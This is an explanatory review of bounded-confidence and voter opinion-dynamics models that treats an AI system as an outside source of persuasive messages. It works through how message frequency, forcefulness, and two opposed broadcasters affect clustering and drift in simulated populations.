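# Opinion-dynamics models of AI persuasion: what they predict for whole populations and where their assumptions fail

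## What the models represent

Opinion dynamics is the study of how people's views change when they influence one another. Researchers choose a rule for how one contact changes a person's view, then apply it many thousands of times to a simulated population to see whether it reaches agreement, splits into two camps, or breaks up into small groups. Some models are simple enough to solve on paper, without a simulation.

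Many of these models also include a sender of messages who stands outside the population. *Opinion dynamics* (Sîrbu, Loreto and colleagues, 2016) reviews such models, in which the sender mostly represents the mass media. The sender can also represent an AI system that talks with a large part of the public. Experiments can measure how far such a system moves one person's opinion, but that person then talks to relatives and colleagues, some of whom have never used the system or have used it without being persuaded. The initial shift could spread through these conversations or die out. Researchers can use an opinion-dynamics model to work out which would happen, given assumptions about who talks to whom and who listens.

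An opinion here is a number between 0 and 1 that represents a person's position on one issue. For a new tax, 0 could mean full opposition and 1 full support. The outside sender is called the source, and S is its position on the same scale. The exposure share, p, is the fraction of a person's contacts that are with the source rather than with other people, so p = 0.1 means one contact in ten.

### Three rules for a change of mind

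The oldest models work by averaging. In those of John French (1956) and Morris DeGroot (1974), each person repeatedly replaces their opinion with a weighted average of everyone's. This strongly favours agreement. *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence Models, Analysis, and Simulation* (Hegselmann and Krause, 2002) shows that a group converges on a single opinion if, for every pair of members, there is a third to whom both give some weight. Real communities often stay divided, and in 1964 Robert Abelson asked "what on earth one must assume" for a model to produce a lasting split. The Friedkin–Johnsen model can produce one by keeping each person partly tied to their starting opinion. Bounded-confidence models instead assume that people ignore opinions too far from their own. The largest difference at which influence still happens is called the confidence bound, ε.

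The first of the two standard versions came out of a European project on farm policy, which needed to know how farmers might take up environmentally friendly practices. Deffuant, Neau and colleagues, in *Mixing beliefs among interacting agents* (2000), let two randomly chosen people meet at each step. If their opinions x and x′ lie within ε of each other, both people move:

x becomes x + μ(x′ − x)

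x′ becomes x′ + μ(x − x′)

In the Deffuant–Weisbuch model, two people don't change their opinions if those opinions differ by more than ε. Otherwise, each person closes a share μ of the gap. This share is called the compromise rate and runs from 0 to 0.5. The model is named partly after the physicist Gérard Weisbuch.

Suppose ε = 0.2 and μ = 0.5. People at 0.40 and 0.56 are 0.16 apart, which is less than ε, so they influence each other. Each moves half the distance to the other, and both end at 0.48. If μ were 0.2, they would end at 0.432 and 0.528. People at 0.56 and 0.80 are 0.24 apart, which is more than ε, so neither moves, whatever the value of μ.

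In the first of these meetings, the pair's average opinion was 0.48 both before and after. If everyone has the same ε, every meeting preserves the pair's average, so conversation among the members can change their individual opinions but not the population's average. Any drift in that average must come from something else, which makes the model convenient for studying the effect of a source.

Deffuant and colleagues suggested that people ignore distant views because of lack of understanding, conflicts of interest or social pressure. In a follow-up paper, *Interacting Agents and Continuous Opinions Dynamics*, Weisbuch, Deffuant and colleagues (2001) also interpreted ε as a person's own uncertainty, which doesn't change the arithmetic. Under this interpretation, people who are less sure of their own view consider a wider range of others.

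Hegselmann and Krause's model, which Ulrich Krause first formulated in 1997, replaces the private meeting with something closer to a group discussion. In each round, everyone simultaneously adopts the average of all opinions within ε of their own, with their own included. Suppose three people stand at 0.40, 0.56 and 0.70, again with ε = 0.2. The person at 0.40 is within ε of only the middle person and moves to 0.48. The middle person is within ε of both others and moves to about 0.553, while the person at 0.70 moves to 0.63. Now all three are within ε of each other, and in the next round they agree exactly, at about 0.554. The process stops after a finite number of rounds, whereas the Deffuant–Weisbuch model usually approaches its end state without reaching it. The average has also risen slightly, from 0.553 to 0.554. Lorenz (2007) points out in *Continuous Opinion Dynamics under Bounded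 Confidence* that the Hegselmann–Krause model preserves the average only when the starting opinions are symmetric around it.

The voter model is older and cruder. Peter Clifford and Aidan Sudbury introduced it in 1973 to describe two species competing for territory. Richard Holley and Thomas Liggett studied it in 1975, and it got its name later, from its use on elections. Each person holds one of two opinions, 0 or 1. At each step, one randomly chosen person copies the opinion of a randomly chosen contact. The model has no confidence bound or compromise. If the chosen person holds 1 and has three contacts at 1 and one at 0, the chance of switching is one in four.

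Copying favours neither opinion. In a population where anyone can meet anyone, the chance that everyone eventually holds opinion 1 therefore exactly equals the share who held it at the start, as Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026) explain in their review of the field, *Opinion dynamics*. A view with 30% support at the start has a 30% chance of being adopted by everyone. Every finite population eventually becomes unanimous, but the average time this takes grows in proportion to the population's size.

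### How many clusters remain

A cluster is a group of people who have converged on nearly the same opinion. Bounded confidence does not obviously produce more than one. When opinions are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the two most extreme people are too far apart to influence each other directly, but influence could in principle pass between them through a chain of people with intermediate opinions.

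Hegselmann and Krause traced how the chain of opinions breaks. People near 0 and 1 have neighbours on one side only, so they move inward, and opinions pile up just inside the edges. These piles then attract people from the thinner regions next to them, including people nearer the middle, who move outward. In a run with ε = 0.2, a gap wider than ε opened after a few rounds, and in this model such a gap never closes. Opinions also split when people meet in pairs, for much the same reason. Deffuant and colleagues showed that when ε is small, any spot with slightly more people than its surroundings draws people away from them.

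The Deffuant–Weisbuch model ends with roughly 1/(2ε) clusters, rounded down. Deffuant and colleagues derived this from the spacing between clusters. A cluster absorbs people up to a distance ε on either side, so neighbouring clusters sit about 2ε apart, and the outermost ones sit about ε from the ends of the scale. Together, n clusters therefore take up (n − 1) × 2ε + 2ε, or 2εn, of a scale of length 1. *Statistical physics of social dynamics* (2007) explains the rule by the weaker requirement that finished clusters must lie at least ε apart, or they would merge. That requirement is true, but alone it would allow about twice as many clusters.

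For ε = 0.2 the rule gives two clusters, and for ε = 0.15 it gives three. Simulations of 1,000 people in *The charm of independent voters* (2025) agree: three clusters at 0.15, typically two between 0.18 and 0.27, and a single cluster around 0.5 for any larger bound. The rule would put the change from two clusters to one at 0.25, so it is slightly off there. Lorenz's calculations also place this consensus threshold near 0.27. (Papers that use a scale from −1 to 1 report bounds twice as large for the same behaviour.)

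The threshold for consensus is lower in the Hegselmann–Krause model, about 0.19 in Lorenz's calculations. Hegselmann and Krause's runs with 625 people ended in 38 separate opinions at ε = 0.01, two camps at 0.15 and consensus at 0.25. The Deffuant–Weisbuch model typically still leaves two camps at 0.25. The people in the two models differ only in whether they talk in pairs or listen to everyone in range at once, which is a reason to be careful with any forecast that depends on an exact value of ε.

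"Consensus" above ε = 0.27 means that one large cluster holds nearly everybody, though small groups can remain near the ends of the scale. Fortunato, in *Universality of the Threshold for Complete Consensus for the Opinion Dynamics* (2004), found that everyone joins one cluster only when ε exceeds 0.5, whatever network connects the people. Deffuant and colleagues saw the small remaining groups, a few percent of the population, and left them out of their counts. *Persuasion dynamics* likewise applies the 1/(2ε) rule to large clusters only.

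The compromise rate, μ, matters much less to the final pattern. A small μ mainly slows the process, although Starnini and colleagues note that it also keeps people with intermediate opinions in place longer, so more people from the edges get drawn into the central clusters. The starting distribution is a bigger worry, because nearly every study that Lorenz surveyed began with opinions spread evenly over the scale, which few real issues resemble.

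### Adding a source

Opinion-dynamics models have included outside sources since at least 1968, when Michael Taylor added communicators with fixed opinions to an averaging model. Sîrbu and colleagues say models usually treat outside information as one more participant, whose opinion influences the others but never changes.

In the Deffuant–Weisbuch model, each contact is then with the source with probability p, and otherwise with another person. When a person with opinion x meets the source, and x is within ε of the source's fixed opinion S, the person's opinion moves to x + μ(S − x). The average opinion can now drift because the source doesn't move toward the person in return.

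With ε = 0.2 and μ = 0.5, the effect of a source at S = 0.70 on the earlier pair at 0.40 and 0.56 depends on who speaks first. If the person at 0.56 hears the source first, they move to 0.63, which is 0.23 from the person at 0.40, so the two can no longer influence each other. If the pair talk first, both settle at 0.48, which is 0.22 from the source, so the source can move neither of them. Either way, the person who started at 0.56 does not pass the source's influence on to the other.

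The simplest method in the Hegselmann–Krause model is to add S to the opinions that a person averages, if it is within range. Researchers call this a constant signal and interpret it as a charismatic leader or a media outlet. The weight of S then depends on how many other opinions are in range, so with 99 others it is one hundredth. To keep the exposure share constant, a modeller instead gives S a fixed weight p, and a person within range of S moves to (1 − p) times the average of nearby opinions plus p times S.

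In the voter model, a person copies the source with probability p and a random contact otherwise. Modelers can get nearly the same result by adding zealots, people who influence others but never change their own opinion. If 50 people in a well-mixed population of 1,000 are zealots for the same view, about one contact in twenty is with a zealot, which corresponds to a p of about 0.05.

None of these rules represents arguments, facts or tone of voice, so whatever makes a source persuasive has to be expressed through ε, μ or p. A measured average effect is not enough to tell which. An average shift of 0.03 could mean that everybody moved by 0.03, or that one person in five moved by 0.15 and the rest ignored the message. The first pattern suggests a wide bound and a small compromise rate, while the second suggests a narrow bound and a larger rate. Bounded-confidence populations with those settings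 end up with different distributions of opinion.

### Very large populations

The result of simulating a thousand people depends partly on the random order in which they meet. The mean-field approximation removes this randomness by describing a very large population as a histogram, which records what share of people hold opinions near 0.1, near 0.2 and so on. It assumes that each person responds to the histogram as a whole, so the chance of meeting someone near 0.3 is the share of people near 0.3. The equations track how these shares change, not what each individual does. Lorenz computed his thresholds this way, using a histogram with 1,001 bars. The method also revealed the small clusters near the ends of the scale, which simulations often miss because the simulated populations are too small to fill them.

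The mean-field approximation ignores connections between particular people. Two friends who have just persuaded each other are more likely to agree than two strangers, but the histogram of opinions doesn't record who is friends with whom. The approximation also ignores chance, which matters in the voter model. If a share x of people hold opinion 1, then switches from 0 to 1 happen at a rate proportional to (1 − x)x, and switches from 1 to 0 at a rate proportional to x(1 − x). These rates cancel, so the mean-field shares never change, yet random switches eventually make every finite population unanimous. This takes so long in a country of millions that the approximation is a good guide for most purposes, but it is a poor guide for a group of thirty.

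### What the basic versions take for granted

The basic models assume homogeneous mixing, fixed susceptibility and a source that does not react, more for convenience than because evidence supports these assumptions. Sîrbu and colleagues wrote in 2016 that tests against real data were still largely lacking. Ten years later, Starnini and colleagues can point to far more data, but they still describe linking it to the models as work in progress.

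Homogeneous mixing is the assumption that any two people are equally likely to meet. Models that include a source usually also assume that everyone has the same exposure share. Deffuant and colleagues used homogeneous mixing but did not believe it was true. They expected people making important decisions to take advice from professionals such as doctors, or from family and business contacts, rather than from random strangers.

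The models represent susceptibility, or how readily a person is moved, through ε and μ. In the basic versions, everyone has the same two values, which never change. Deffuant and colleagues conceded that there was "no reason to suppose" openness to discussion was constant across a population, or even the same for both people in a conversation. They kept it constant for simplicity, and guessed that their results would hold if people's bounds did not vary much.

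Finally, the source holds a single position S throughout and presents it to everyone. This roughly describes a newspaper that prints one editorial for all its readers. A chatbot, by contrast, reads each user's reply before writing its next message, and it can make a different case to each person.

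## One fixed broadcaster in a bounded-confidence population

In several bounded-confidence models, a fixed source can win over fewer people by broadcasting more often. The source can move only people within ε of its position. Frequent messages quickly pull in the people nearest the source, who then lose contact with people further away and can no longer bring them closer.

In *How to make an efficient propaganda* (2006), Carletti, Fanelli and colleagues studied how often a sender should repeat one fixed message, S. They used the Deffuant–Weisbuch model, with μ = 0.5 and N people whose opinions start out spread evenly from 0 to 1. After every T meetings, the whole population hears the message at once, and those within range move halfway to S. They ran the model until opinions settled, then measured the share of people at S.

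T is the number of meetings across the whole population between one message and the next. Each meeting involves two people, so a person has on average 2T/N conversations per message. With 200 people and T = 1,000, a person has ten conversations per message, which gives the message an exposure share of one in eleven.

### How long people take to agree

The best value of T depends on how fast people would agree if the source were silent. Carletti and colleagues estimated this time from the number of distinct opinions. When two people meet at the midpoint, they leave with the same opinion, so a round of successful meetings cuts the number of distinct opinions in a cluster roughly in half. A cluster of n people then needs about log₂ n rounds. It takes N/2 meetings for everyone to have met someone once, but only a share of roughly ε of random meetings are between people close enough to influence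 each other. A successful round therefore takes about N/(2ε) meetings. If a cluster holds about 2εN people, the time to reach agreement is

T_c ≈ N/(2ε) × log₂(2εN)

In simulations with several values of ε, the measured times rose in proportion to this estimate. The factor depends on how close two opinions must be to count as the same.

For 200 people with ε = 0.4, N/(2ε) is 250 and log₂(160) is about 7.32, so the formula gives about 1,830 meetings, or about 18 conversations per person.

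### Openness and the position of the message

Carletti and colleagues drew a diagram with ε on one axis and the position of the message on the other. It has four zones, which differ in how the result depends on T.

| Zone | Confidence bound | Whom the message can reach at the start | When everyone ends at S |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Larger than the distance from S to the far end of the scale | Everyone | Always |
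| II | Above 0.28, and large enough to reach 0.5 but not the far end | People up to the middle and somewhat beyond | When T is above a minimum |
| III | Above 0.28, but too small to reach 0.5 | People on the source's side only | When T is between a minimum and a maximum |
| IV | Below 0.28 | People near S | Never |

For a message at 0.1, zone I starts at ε = 0.9, zone II runs from 0.4 to 0.9, and zone III runs from 0.28 to 0.4. A message at 0.4 has no zone III, because any bound above 0.28 reaches from there to the middle. Zone III exists only for messages below 0.22 or above 0.78, so only a sender with a fairly extreme position can lose by waiting too long.

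Zone I requires a confidence bound above 0.5, which Carletti and colleagues considered unrealistic. In zone II, people left to themselves would gather near 0.5, within the message's range. A sender who waits for this can always reach them, but one who doesn't wait splits the population.

The line at 0.28 is close to the consensus threshold of about 0.27 that Lorenz calculated for the same model without a source. Below it, the population splits into separate clusters with or without the message, which can win only people who started near it. The share who end at S rises linearly with ε and doesn't depend on T or S, so neither a milder nor a more frequent message wins more people. Carletti and colleagues compared populations with two clusters to two-party countries and those with more clusters to multiparty ones. With only two clusters, each covers a wide stretch of the scale, so a message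 from one side can still win over some people who would otherwise have joined the other.

These results use a compromise rate of 0.5 for both the message and conversations. Other rates for the message move the boundaries between the zones but don't change the overall pattern.

### A message at 0.1 to 200 people

Carletti and colleagues showed three runs with N = 200, ε = 0.4 and S = 0.1 that differed only in the time between messages.

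| Meetings between messages (T) | Conversations per person between messages | Exposure share | Final opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 | 33% | A cluster at 0.1 and an opposing one near 0.7 |
| 1,150 | 11.5 | 8% | Everyone at 0.1 |
| 2,700 | 27 | 4% | A cluster at 0.1 and another close to 0.5 |

To see what goes wrong at T = 200, suppose the first message arrives before anyone has talked. It reaches everyone from 0 to 0.5 and moves them halfway toward 0.1, to between 0.05 and 0.30. Nobody above 0.5 moves, so no one is left between 0.30 and 0.50. A person at 0.8 could previously talk with people between 0.4 and 0.5, who would have drawn them toward the source, but those people are now out of range. Everyone above 0.70 can now talk only with others in the upper half, where the average opinion is 0.75.

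In the actual run, people had two conversations each before the first message, so the split was less clean, but the population still divided. Carletti and colleagues found that the opposing cluster forms about halfway between 0.5 and the mirror image of the message (0.9 here), which puts it near 0.7. Its members are about 0.6 from the source, so they ignore every later message and everyone who has adopted the source's opinion. No cluster remains in the middle, where most people would have ended up without the campaign.

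Carletti and colleagues likened this to the overexposure that public figures and advertisers try to avoid. But the model does not include irritation, and nobody in it moves away from a message. The opposing cluster forms only because people on the far side have lost the moderates they used to talk with.

At T = 1,150, people have had time to move inward from both ends before the first message. Suppose all opinions are by then between 0.42 and 0.58. That message moves the lower half of the group to between 0.26 and 0.30, while the upper half stays between 0.50 and 0.58. The two most distant people are now 0.32 apart, which is less than ε, so everyone can still influence everyone else. Conversation brings them together at about 0.41. The next message is within range of the whole group and moves it to about 0.26. The one after that moves it to about 0.18, and later messages continue to move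 it toward 0.1.

A person who started at 0.9 would have ignored the message until moderates drew that person's opinion closer to it. *How does propaganda influence the opinion dynamics of a population?* (2017) describes a similar indirect effect in another bounded-confidence model, where propaganda aimed at the most extreme members of a population also converted people who were not extreme, through their conversations with others.

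At T = 2,700, the first message comes after the 1,830 meetings people need to reach agreement, so nearly everyone is already close to 0.5. If they have settled at 0.51, the message is 0.41 away and they all ignore it. Further conversation doesn't move them toward the message, because they already agree with each other. The cluster at 0.1 probably consists of people who were still near that end of the scale when the message arrived. There is no cluster on the opposite side.

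Carletti and colleagues used T_c as a rough estimate of the longest useful gap between messages. The estimate has the right order of magnitude and correctly falls slightly when ε rises from 0.38 to 0.40. But these runs lie on the border between zones II and III, because the message is 0.4 from the middle and ε is also 0.4. With 200 random starting opinions, the average typically differs from 0.5 by about 0.02. A group that settled at 0.49 would be within range, and the sender could win it over however long the wait had been. The failure at T = 2,700 is therefore partly due to chance, whereas the split at T = 200 doesn't depend on such a small difference.

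The ranking of the schedules also depends on the sender's goal. If the T = 200 run left two equal camps at 0.1 and 0.7, the average opinion would be 0.4, whereas a cluster near 0.5 that ignores the message leaves the average almost where it started. Neither schedule suits a sender who needs everyone to agree, but a sender who only wants to shift the average would do better sending messages too often than too rarely.

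### More forceful messages and more radicals

A sender can also increase the pressure by making each message move listeners further, without sending more messages. Gargiulo, Lottini and Mazzoni (2008) varied this force in *The saturation threshold of public opinion*. They simulated 1,000 people in a network where those with extreme opinions mostly knew others like themselves and had narrower confidence bounds. The source held an opinion at one end of the scale and addressed everyone once per round. Its force, which ranged from 0 to 1, multiplied the size of each listener's change in opinion.

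In one of the settings that Gargiulo and colleagues used, with opinions converted to the 0-to-1 scale, a source at 1.0 moves a listener at 0.80 to about 0.81 with a message of force 0.1, and to 0.87 with a message of force 1. Even a weak campaign pulled the central cluster to the source's position. As the force approached 1, however, that cluster shrank and another grew near the opposite end, even in populations that would have reached complete agreement without a campaign.

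Gargiulo and colleagues call this a reaction effect, although in their model, too, listeners only move toward the source. They also note that overly strong media prevented consensus in Robert Axelrod's model of culture, in which people hold a list of separate traits and copy from those they already resemble. Their short paper shows example runs at forces of 0, 0.1 and 1 but doesn't give cluster sizes, so it is better evidence that the effect exists than of how large it is.

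Hegselmann (2014), in *Bounded Confidence, Radical Groups, and Charismatic Leaders*, instead varied the number of people who promote the source's position. He added between 1 and 50 radicals to a Hegselmann–Krause averaging model of 50 ordinary people. The radicals all held the opinion 0.9 and never changed it. He tried each number of radicals with 50 values of ε, from 0.01 to 0.50, for a total of 2,500 combinations. In this model, one leader whose opinion counts as much as that of 20 ordinary people has the same effect as 20 radicals.

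For some values of ε, the number of ordinary people who ended at 0.9 stayed the same or fell slightly with each increase in the number of radicals. For other values, a few radicals drew nobody to 0.9, a larger group drew all 50, and a still larger group drew fewer than 50.

Two rounds of averaging show how this can happen. Hegselmann spaced the ordinary people evenly along the scale. With ε = 0.2, the radicals at 0.9 are in range for someone at 0.73 but not for someone at 0.61. The person at 0.73 also has 21 ordinary opinions in range, including their own, and these average 0.73. Adding 5 radicals moves this person to 0.76 in the first round, while adding 50 moves them to 0.85. The person at 0.61 doesn't move in either case, because the opinions in their range average 0.61.

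In the second round, the effect on the person at 0.61 depends on the number of radicals. With 5 radicals, several of the people who have just moved are still within 0.2 and balance the pull from lower opinions, so this person stays at about 0.61. With 50 radicals, everyone who heard them has moved to 0.84 or higher, out of range. The person at 0.61 now averages only opinions from about 0.41 to 0.69 and falls to 0.55, further from the radicals. Small groups of radicals can also lose contact with the rest, as in Hegselmann's example with 5 radicals and ε = 0.2, where the chain of influence broke in the fourth round.

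Hegselmann ran each combination only once, always starting from the same evenly spaced opinions. He warned that this even spacing could hide effects of the random clumps and gaps in a real population. He also hadn't checked whether the results depend on the ratio of radicals to ordinary people or on their absolute numbers. *Bounded Confidence Revisited* (Hegselmann 2023) later showed that the basic model is more erratic than he and Krause had thought in 2002. As ε rises, a consensus can appear and then break down again. Finding every such change requires exact fractions, because even the slightest rounding error can interfere. The precise boundaries in the 2014 results are therefore less reliable than the general finding that more radicals can win over fewer people.

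Other work supports the general finding. *Opinion dynamics under the influence of radical groups, charismatic leaders* (Hegselmann and Krause, 2015) studied a constant signal of adjustable intensity and found that "the more intensive signal may have less effect". *Noisy bounded confidence models for opinion dynamics* (Goddard, Gooding and colleagues, 2020) added continual random changes to everyone's opinion and still found cases where more radicals ended up with fewer followers. *Social Influence of Competing Groups and Leaders in Opinion Dynamics* (Glass and Glass, 2020) found the effect even among competing stubborn groups, where in many cases the most successful group was intermediate in size.

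### Cheap, high-volume AI content

A language model can write another message at almost no cost, so a sender who used to pay for one advertisement a month can now afford several messages a day. In the model of Carletti and colleagues, this lowers T, the time between messages. If people are open enough to reach agreement on their own, a lower T can create an opposing camp where a slower campaign would have won everyone over. If they are less open, the extra messages make no difference.

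If each person discusses the issue with someone twice a week, the successful campaign in the worked example would send a message about every six weeks, since it allowed 11.5 conversations between messages. With daily messages, people would hear from the source three to four times for every conversation they had with each other. That corresponds to a T of about 29, and messages were already too frequent at a T of 200.

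These figures come from a population of 200. Again with ε = 0.4, the formula for T_c implies about 18 conversations per person at that size and about 49 in a population of a million. If the useful gap grows in the same way, larger populations need longer pauses between messages.

A more persuasive AI system could have the same problem without sending more messages. In the model of Gargiulo and colleagues, opposition grew because each message moved its listeners further. A company that tested messages on individuals would pick the most forceful version, since it produces the largest immediate shift. The company wouldn't learn from the test that those listeners had stopped influencing their more distant friends.

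The prediction that volume backfires is about repeating one position to everyone. Carletti and colleagues assumed that every message reaches everybody, so their model leaves out the new people a little-known sender could reach by sending more. It also leaves out a common reason to use AI, which is to give different people different messages. A source could approach someone at 0.8 with a position of 0.6, then become more extreme. A later section covers sources that change position in this way.

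### What depends on the sharp cut-off

All of these bounded-confidence models cut influence off completely at ε. In *Robust Clustering in Generalized Bounded Confidence Models*, Kurahashi-Nakamura, Mäs and Lorenz (2016) tested how much depends on this rule. They simulated a population of 1,000 with no broadcaster and gave people a 0.001 chance of being influenced by an opinion beyond the bound. Clusters that would otherwise have stayed apart eventually merged, even when ε was very small.

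The same small chance would undermine the opposing cluster near 0.7. Suppose each member has a one-in-a-thousand chance of accepting any out-of-range message, and stays with the source after accepting one. Half of the cluster would leave after about 700 messages, which would take almost two years at one message a day or ten weeks at ten a day. Conversations with the remaining members would pull some people back, so the real process would be slower. But the source never moves, and sending many messages would help it over a long enough period.

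Three of the predictions therefore depend on the exact cut-off: that the opposing cluster is permanent, that a message can win only nearby people when ε is below 0.28, and that a sender can wait too long. Each requires that some people never respond to a message just outside their range. A softer rule could still leave a population divided for much longer than an election campaign. When Kurahashi-Nakamura and colleagues let influence fade gradually with distance instead of stopping at a bound, one set of 20 simulated populations took about 30,000 rounds on average to agree.

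Stable clusters also came back when people sometimes switched to a random opinion for reasons unrelated to social influence, such as when a new employee replaces one who leaves. With a 10% chance of such a switch at each update, clusters survived despite occasional influence across the bound, losing and gaining members at about the same rate. At 50% the clusters disappeared, because opinions changed at random too often for groups to form. A later section covers experiments on how sharply real people's responses fall off with distance in opinion.

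Some changes to the model make frequent messages more useful. Vaz Martins, Pineda and Toral (2010), in *Mass media and repulsive interactions in continuous-opinion dynamics*, kept the sharp cut-off but made some relationships repulsive, so that two people with similar opinions moved apart when they met. With ε = 0.1, far below the 0.28 threshold, the source could win over the whole population once about 30% of relationships were repulsive. Repulsion kept clusters loose, so people drifted between them and eventually came within range of the source. They could also drift away again, so the source had to win people faster than they dispersed. When a large share of relationships were repulsive, only frequent messages achieved this.

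The advantage of rare messages can also appear without a cut-off. *Opinion dynamics with disagreement and modulated information* (Sîrbu, Loreto and colleagues, 2012) models 300 people who each divide their support among five options. When two people meet, they move either closer together or further apart, and the more their preferences overlap, the more likely they are to move closer. After a conversation, a person also has a set probability of encountering a fixed message, so people hear it at different times, as they would with a chatbot.

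One message gave 80% of its support to one option and 20% to another. In a population whose preferences already overlapped considerably, everyone adopted this position when they rarely encountered the message, but more frequent exposure won over fewer people. Under rare exposure, the population first formed a single group, which the message then slowly shifted, much as in the T = 1,150 run. When a message instead gave all its support to one option, rare exposure drove the whole group away from it. Frequent exposure won some people over, but the message's success stayed limited however often people encountered it.

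## Two opposed broadcasters and the drift toward one of them

Zheng and Porter (2026), in *Drift Behavior in a Bounded-Confidence Opinion Model with Media Influence*, describe a population in which two sources that hold opposite positions and reach the same number of people don't cancel each other out. People who have gathered at the midpoint move together toward one of the sources and stay near it for a long time, although the rules treat both sources alike.

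Zheng and Porter used an opinion scale from −1 to 1, so a confidence bound of 0.5 corresponds to 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale. One source stays at M and the other at −M. At each step, the simulation picks one person at random. With probability p = 0.1, that person hears from a source and moves halfway to its position. Otherwise the person meets someone else, as in the Deffuant–Weisbuch model with μ = 0.5. Because a conversation involves two people and a message only one, about one in nineteen of a person's contacts is with a source.

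The model extends one by Pineda and Buendía (2014), in *Mass media and heterogeneous bounds of confidence in continuous opinion dynamics*, in which a single source could move only people within their confidence bound. Zheng and Porter dropped that limit for sources, because mass media reach people of all opinions. Instead, people in their model tend to choose the source they agree with. A person with opinion x who hears from a source hears the positive one with probability

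q = 1/(1 + e^(−5x))

The 5 is the steepness of the preference. The two sources are equally likely at x = 0, and the positive source's share rises to 62% at x = 0.1 and 92% at x = 0.5.

In the simulations, people formed two clusters when ε was small and one when it was larger. With sources at 0.5 and −0.5, the change came at an ε of about 0.5. The drift occurs only above that value.

### An equation for one cluster

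Suppose everyone holds the same opinion x. Conversations then change nothing, and only the sources can move anybody. A message from the positive source moves a person by (M − x)/2, and one from the negative source moves them by (−M − x)/2. Weighting these moves by q and 1 − q gives an average move per message of

½[M(2q − 1) − x]

The quantity 2q − 1 equals tanh(5x/2). The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1 and equals 0 when x = 0.

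Zheng and Porter measured time in units of N/2 steps, where N is the number of people. In one unit, the simulation picks each person half a time on average, so each person hears p/2 messages. Multiplying the average move by p/2 gives the speed of the cluster:

dx/dt = (p/4)[M tanh(5x/2) − x]

The term M tanh(5x/2) pulls the cluster outward, because people on the positive side hear the positive source more often. The term −x pulls it back, because a message from the far source moves them farther than one from the near source.

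When a cluster is at 0.1 and the sources are at 0.5 and −0.5, 62% of messages move people up by 0.2, and 38% move them down by 0.3. The average move is about 0.011 upward, away from the midpoint. With sources at 0.3 and −0.3, the percentages stay the same, but the moves shrink to 0.1 up and 0.2 down. The average move is now about 0.013 downward, so the cluster returns to the midpoint.

The dividing line between these cases follows from the fact that tanh(5x/2) is close to 5x/2 when x is small. Near the midpoint, the equation becomes

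dx/dt ≈ (p/4)(5M/2 − 1)x

A small deviation from the midpoint shrinks if 5M/2 is less than 1 and grows if it is greater, so the midpoint becomes unstable when M exceeds 0.4. On the 0-to-1 scale, this happens when one source is below 0.3 and the other above 0.7. Zheng and Porter proved that for M up to 0.4, a cluster can stay only at the midpoint.

The threshold depends on how strongly people prefer the agreeable source. If the steepness is β instead of 5, the same calculation gives a threshold of 2/β. At a steepness of 2, the threshold would be 1, the end of the scale, so no pair of sources could set off a drift.

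Above the threshold, a cluster at exactly 0 would stay there, but real populations are never perfectly balanced. The average of 10,000 random starting opinions typically differs from 0 by about 0.006, and the random order of messages adds to the imbalance, so chance determines which source benefits. With M = 0.5, a small deviation doubles each time people hear another five or six messages.

The message probability p multiplies the whole equation, so it sets the speed of the drift but not its end point. Doubling p halves the time the drift takes. The confidence bound ε doesn't appear in the equation, and the end point didn't seem to depend on it in the simulations either. Conversation still affects the outcome because it holds the cluster together. If people never talked to each other, each would wander independently toward one source or the other, with about half going each way, and the population's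 average would stay near 0.

### Where the drift stops

The cluster stops where the two pulls balance, at

x = M tanh(5x/2)

This equation has no simple algebraic solution, but repeated substitution solves it. For M = 0.5, starting from x = 0.5 gives 0.424, then 0.393, then 0.377, and the values settle at about 0.355. At that point, 85.5% of messages come from the near source and move people up by 0.0725, while 14.5% come from the far source and move them down by 0.4275. The two effects balance because multiplying each share by its shift gives 0.062. For M = 1, the cluster stops at 0.986, very close to the source, because fewer than 1% of the messages reaching it come from the other side.

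Zheng and Porter instead give a closed formula for the end point:

x* = (4/5) arccosh(√(5M/2))

Here arccosh is the inverse of the hyperbolic cosine. The formula gives 0.385 for M = 0.5 and 0.825 for M = 1, but neither value solves the equation. Substituting x = 0.385 with M = 0.5 gives a right-hand side of 0.373, so a cluster there would move back toward the midpoint. Substituting x = 0.825 with M = 1 gives 0.968, so the cluster would keep moving outward.

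| Source position (M) | End point from the equation | End point from the closed formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 or less | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.355 | 0.385 |
| 0.64 | 0.570 | 0.570 |
| 0.8 | 0.766 | 0.705 |
| 1 | 0.986 | 0.825 |

The formula approximates the end point by doubling the opinion at which the drift is fastest. It would be exact if the drift sped up and slowed down symmetrically between the midpoint and the end point. The drift is nearly symmetric for moderate values of M, but when the sources are far apart, the cluster is still moving quickly well past halfway.

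### Simulations with 10,000 to 80,000 people

In the simulations, drift appeared once M passed roughly 0.4, as the equation predicts. Zheng and Porter then compared the path of the drift in populations of 10,000, 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000, with M = 0.5 and everyone starting at 0.01. They averaged 100 runs for each size. Larger populations reached their end point sooner, but at every size that end point was noticeably below the 0.385 given by the closed formula.

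To close the gap, Zheng and Porter subtracted 0.008 from M, and they report that roughly the same correction worked for other source positions. They attributed the error to their simplifying assumptions, such as treating the cluster as a single point, but the closed formula also contributes to it. With M = 0.492, the formula gives 0.370, which must be about where the simulated cluster stopped. That is below the formula's original value but above 0.355, the exact solution of the equation. Anyone using the exact solution would therefore have to add about 0.008 to M, not subtract it. At M = 1, the correction changes the formula's result only from 0.825 to 0.821.

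The correction improves the predicted timing more. Zheng and Porter's estimate of how long the drift takes was poor for most values of M between 0.41 and 0.5. Close to the threshold, the drift speed is proportional to M − 0.4, so lowering M from 0.41 to 0.402 cuts the speed by four fifths. The correction raised the share of the variation in simulated drift times explained by the estimate from 84% to 95%.

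In a longer run with M and ε both at 0.65, the main cluster drifted toward the positive source and stopped after about 3 million steps. At about 10 million steps, a second large cluster appeared on the other side, which the one-cluster equation can't represent. This cluster was still growing when the simulation ended at 50 million steps.

The rules suggest how people could leave the main cluster. For M = 0.65, the equation puts the cluster at about 0.58. A member who hears the negative source moves to −0.03, 0.62 from the others and just within the bound, so the next conversation will probably bring this person back. But if the next contact is another message from the negative source, the person moves to −0.34, where the cluster is outside the bound, and from then on mostly hears the negative source. Once enough people have made this move, they can keep each other from moving back. The equation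 leaves this out because it assumes that everyone shares one opinion.

The one-sided state may therefore be temporary, but it can last a long time. In a population of 10,000, 3 million steps amount to about 30 messages and 540 conversations per person. If people discuss the issue twice a week, the drift takes about five years, and the second cluster appears after about 17 years. More frequent messages would shorten both periods.

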